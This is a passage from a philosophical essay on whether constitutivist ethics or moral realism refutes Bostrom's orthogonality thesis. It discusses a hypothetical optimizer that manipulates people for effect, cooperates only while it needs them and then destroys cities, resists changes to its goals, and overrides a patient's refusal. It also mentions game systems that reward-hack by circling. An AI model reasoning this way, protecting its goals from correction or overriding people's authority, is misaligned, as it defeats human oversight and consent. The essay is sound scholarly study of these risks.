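Promises cover only what people think of in advance, and a long partnership brings much that nobody foresaw. When Ana falls ill, or a flood destroys half the stock, human partners ask what each can fairly expect of the other. The optimizer would instead predict what Ana would accept and what she would do if disappointed. It might be better at this than most people are at being fair, and she might never notice the difference.

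Such cooperation seems possible as long as both sides have something to offer or withhold. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined a case where one side does not, in which rational creatures live among human beings but are too weak ever to make anyone feel the effects of their resentment. He thought people should treat these creatures gently but would not owe them justice. Darwall's account is partly meant to reject this conclusion, because the creatures could still demand better treatment. But an optimizer that became much more powerful than human beings would have only Hume's reason for gentleness toward them, and only if it valued their welfare.

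An optimizer living among people would no doubt sometimes say "You owe me that money", because people often pay when told this. But Darwall's argument is about what a person presupposes when she means it, whereas the optimizer would say it for its effect. If Ana replied that it must then owe her things too, it would consider whether agreeing would help. In a footnote, Korsgaard is tempted to go further than Darwall and say that talking to someone and expecting to be understood is enough, because telling people something is commanding them to think certain thoughts. But a hunter who imitates a duck's call also relies on the ducks to take it in a certain way, without commanding them to do anything.

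### Shmagents

Suppose Korsgaard or Samuel is right that nothing counts as an agent unless it is committed to valuing every rational agent. In *Agency, Shmagency* (2006), David Enoch asked why anyone should care about being an agent. Someone might be content to be a "shmagent", who does most of what agents do but lacks whatever commitment agency is supposed to involve. A person who moves chess pieces without trying to checkmate anyone may not be playing chess, but that gives him a reason to try for checkmate only if he has a reason to play chess.

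Luca Ferrero (2009) replied that agency differs from chess because no one can step outside it. A player can leave the board and ask whether chess is worth playing. A person who asks whether agency is worth having is looking for reasons and weighing them, so she is already exercising agency. Enoch answered that being unable to escape an activity does not by itself give someone a reason to meet its standards. A prisoner whose guards make him play chess for the rest of his life may still have no reason to want to win.

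Samuel reports that the debate has since led many philosophers to a compromise that disappoints constitutivists. They grant that agency may be inescapable if it is defined thinly enough, but hold that a definition that thin does not yield morality. Schafer thinks the shmagency objection is less damaging than this suggests, since it applies only to philosophers who hope to leave the skeptic with nothing to ask. Constitutivism could still explain where norms come from, and on Schafer's reading, Kant did not use it to answer the question "Why be moral?"

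Ferrero's reply works best against a person who demands a reason to be an agent, because she already exercises agency in asking. A paperclip maximizer never has to ask for such a reason. It can know the whole literature on agency and keep making paperclips, without caring whether philosophers call it an agent or a shmagent.

This creates a dilemma for anyone who uses constitutivism against the orthogonality thesis. A machine might plan years ahead, learn from its mistakes, trade with people while it needs them, and then turn their cities into paperclips. If this machine is an agent, then an agent need not value every rational agent, and the constitutivist's premise is false. If it is not an agent, the premise may be true, but its truth would not stop the machine from destroying cities.

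A constitutivist can reply that the machine is an agent that violates its own commitments. A house with a leaking roof is still a house, but a bad one, because houses are for sheltering people. Korsgaard needs to say something like this anyway, since otherwise no agent could act badly. This is a good reply to the dilemma as a challenge to the premise's truth, but it gives up the use of constitutivism as a safeguard.

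The commitment restrains an agent only if the agent minds violating it. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about the goals an intelligent agent *could* have, including goals it would be mistaken to have.

The mistake would matter more if it made the agent less capable. Walden quotes Korsgaard's conclusion that respect for humanity is "a necessary condition of effective action". By effective action Korsgaard means making a difference in the world that is genuinely one's own, and a slave trader may fail at that even if his business succeeds. If she meant that agents without such respect achieve less of what they set out to do, her conclusion would directly contradict the orthogonality thesis, but it would also be false, since slave traders ran profitable businesses for generations. So she and Bostrom could both be right, because even if every fully rational agent must respect persons, a machine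 that plans better than any human being might not be fully rational.

### Would a superintelligence be moral?

Other critics of the orthogonality thesis start from intelligence rather than a theory of agency. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that people who expect a superintelligence to destroy humanity use the word "intelligence" in two ways. These people imagine a general intelligence like the human kind, only greater, when they say that it would escape human control, but they mean only skill at reaching a given goal when they say that it could have any goal.

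Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who has to keep asking what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A machine would need the general's broader ability to become dangerous. A Go program that thinks only about the board will not rob a bank to bribe its opponent. But if it can think about banks and bribes, Müller and Cannon see no reason why it could not also think that some things matter more than winning at Go, or that dominating the world might violate people's rights.

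Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, accepts that it could have these thoughts. It might even write excellent papers on ethics. But if all it wants is paperclips, concluding that paperclips are not worth wanting gives it no motive to change, because changing would lead to fewer paperclips. This seems right. People often understand a norm without accepting it, as an anthropologist may do with a taboo.

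But people sometimes give up a goal after thinking about it, and Müller and Cannon ask why a superintelligence would not. Dung suggests that people's truly final goals may be biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This is not very convincing, since hunger strikers refuse food on principle, even if they still feel hungry. Dung's better suggestion is that developers train many AI systems by rewarding them for certain results, and the same methods can make a system good at earning almost any reward. Some game-playing systems have learned to collect points by moving in circles forever instead of playing the game as its designers intended.

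Such examples show that skill does not depend on having a sensible reward. They do not show that a system comes to want the reward itself, and Dung leaves open whether a wide variety of rewards could also produce the ability to solve complicated real-world problems. *Arguing orthogonality published form* appeals instead to AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that no real computer could run but that can be given essentially any goal. This is consistent with Müller and Cannon's view, since they point out that AIXI cannot revise its goal, which is the ability in dispute.

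Moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, suggests another argument against orthogonality. Dung attributes it to Olle Häggström (2018):

1. There are objective moral truths.
2. It is possible to know them, so a superintelligence would know them.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something is motivated to do it.
4. So a superintelligence would be motivated to do what it morally ought to do.

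Philosophers call step 3 moral internalism. In a 2020 survey, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned toward moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned toward internalism. If the two views were independent, roughly 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are especially likely to reject internalism, so the real figure is probably lower.

Many internalists accept only a weaker version of step 3, on which moral judgments motivate agents who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither. Dung argues that the conclusion does not follow even from the strong version. Amoralists talk sensibly about right and wrong but do not care about acting morally. Internalists usually say that amoralists use moral words without quite meaning them, and so do not *sincerely* judge that they ought to act. They can say the same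 about a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and then kills everyone, though Dung notes that this is not comforting.

Dung's reply also casts doubt on step 2. If a sincere moral judgment requires motivation, a mind without that motivation does not make the judgment, and so lacks moral knowledge in the full sense. Greater intelligence would help it predict what moral people say, but it could not simply work out the moral truth and then become motivated by it.

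### Good values without claims

An agent with good goals can still wrong someone, as Bob's doctor did when he gave Bob the feeding tube. Yet Dung writes that if a superintelligence necessarily had good goals, there would be no need to worry about harm from it. Critics of orthogonality mostly share this assumption, since they hope to show that its goals would be good.

Suppose the critics are right, and a superintelligence that started out caring only about Go learns exactly how much health, friendship, knowledge and independence are really worth. It then sets out to bring about as much of what is valuable as it can. It has replaced a bad ranking of outcomes with the true one, but all its reasons still come from a ranking. It would override Bob if the tube did enough good, though it would explain everything first, act gently, and perhaps feel real sorrow that he minded.

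The superintelligence's knowledge would make matters worse for Bob. An ordinary optimizer, like the machine in the off-switch game, has a reason to leave a decision to a person who is more likely than it is to be right. A superintelligence with the true values would rarely have this reason, because a person would rarely be more likely than it is to be right.

A moral realist can answer that the moral truths may include truths about claims. If Bob has the authority to refuse the tube, a mind that knew every moral truth would know that he does. But an optimizer could know this as a bystander does and still not treat Bob's authority as a reason. To recognize his claim, it would have to stop being an optimizer, and Bostrom's point that agents have reason to preserve their goals applies to good goals too. By the optimizer's own ranking, a later self that let Bob's refusal settle the matter would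 sometimes bring about less good. So even a perfectly benevolent optimizer would have a reason to resist the change, unless people's trust was worth more to it than the good it would give up.

Müller and Cannon mention in passing that there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, and that a superintelligence might reach this conclusion without necessarily harming anyone. Dung says in a footnote that if extinction were morally good, people probably ought not to resist a machine that brought it about. That may be true if "morally good" already takes everyone's claims into account, but it does not follow if the phrase means only that the world would be better without human beings. Even if a machine painlessly made everyone infertile because it had correctly calculated that this would have the best outcome, people could still object, as Bob did, that the decision was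 not the machine's to make.
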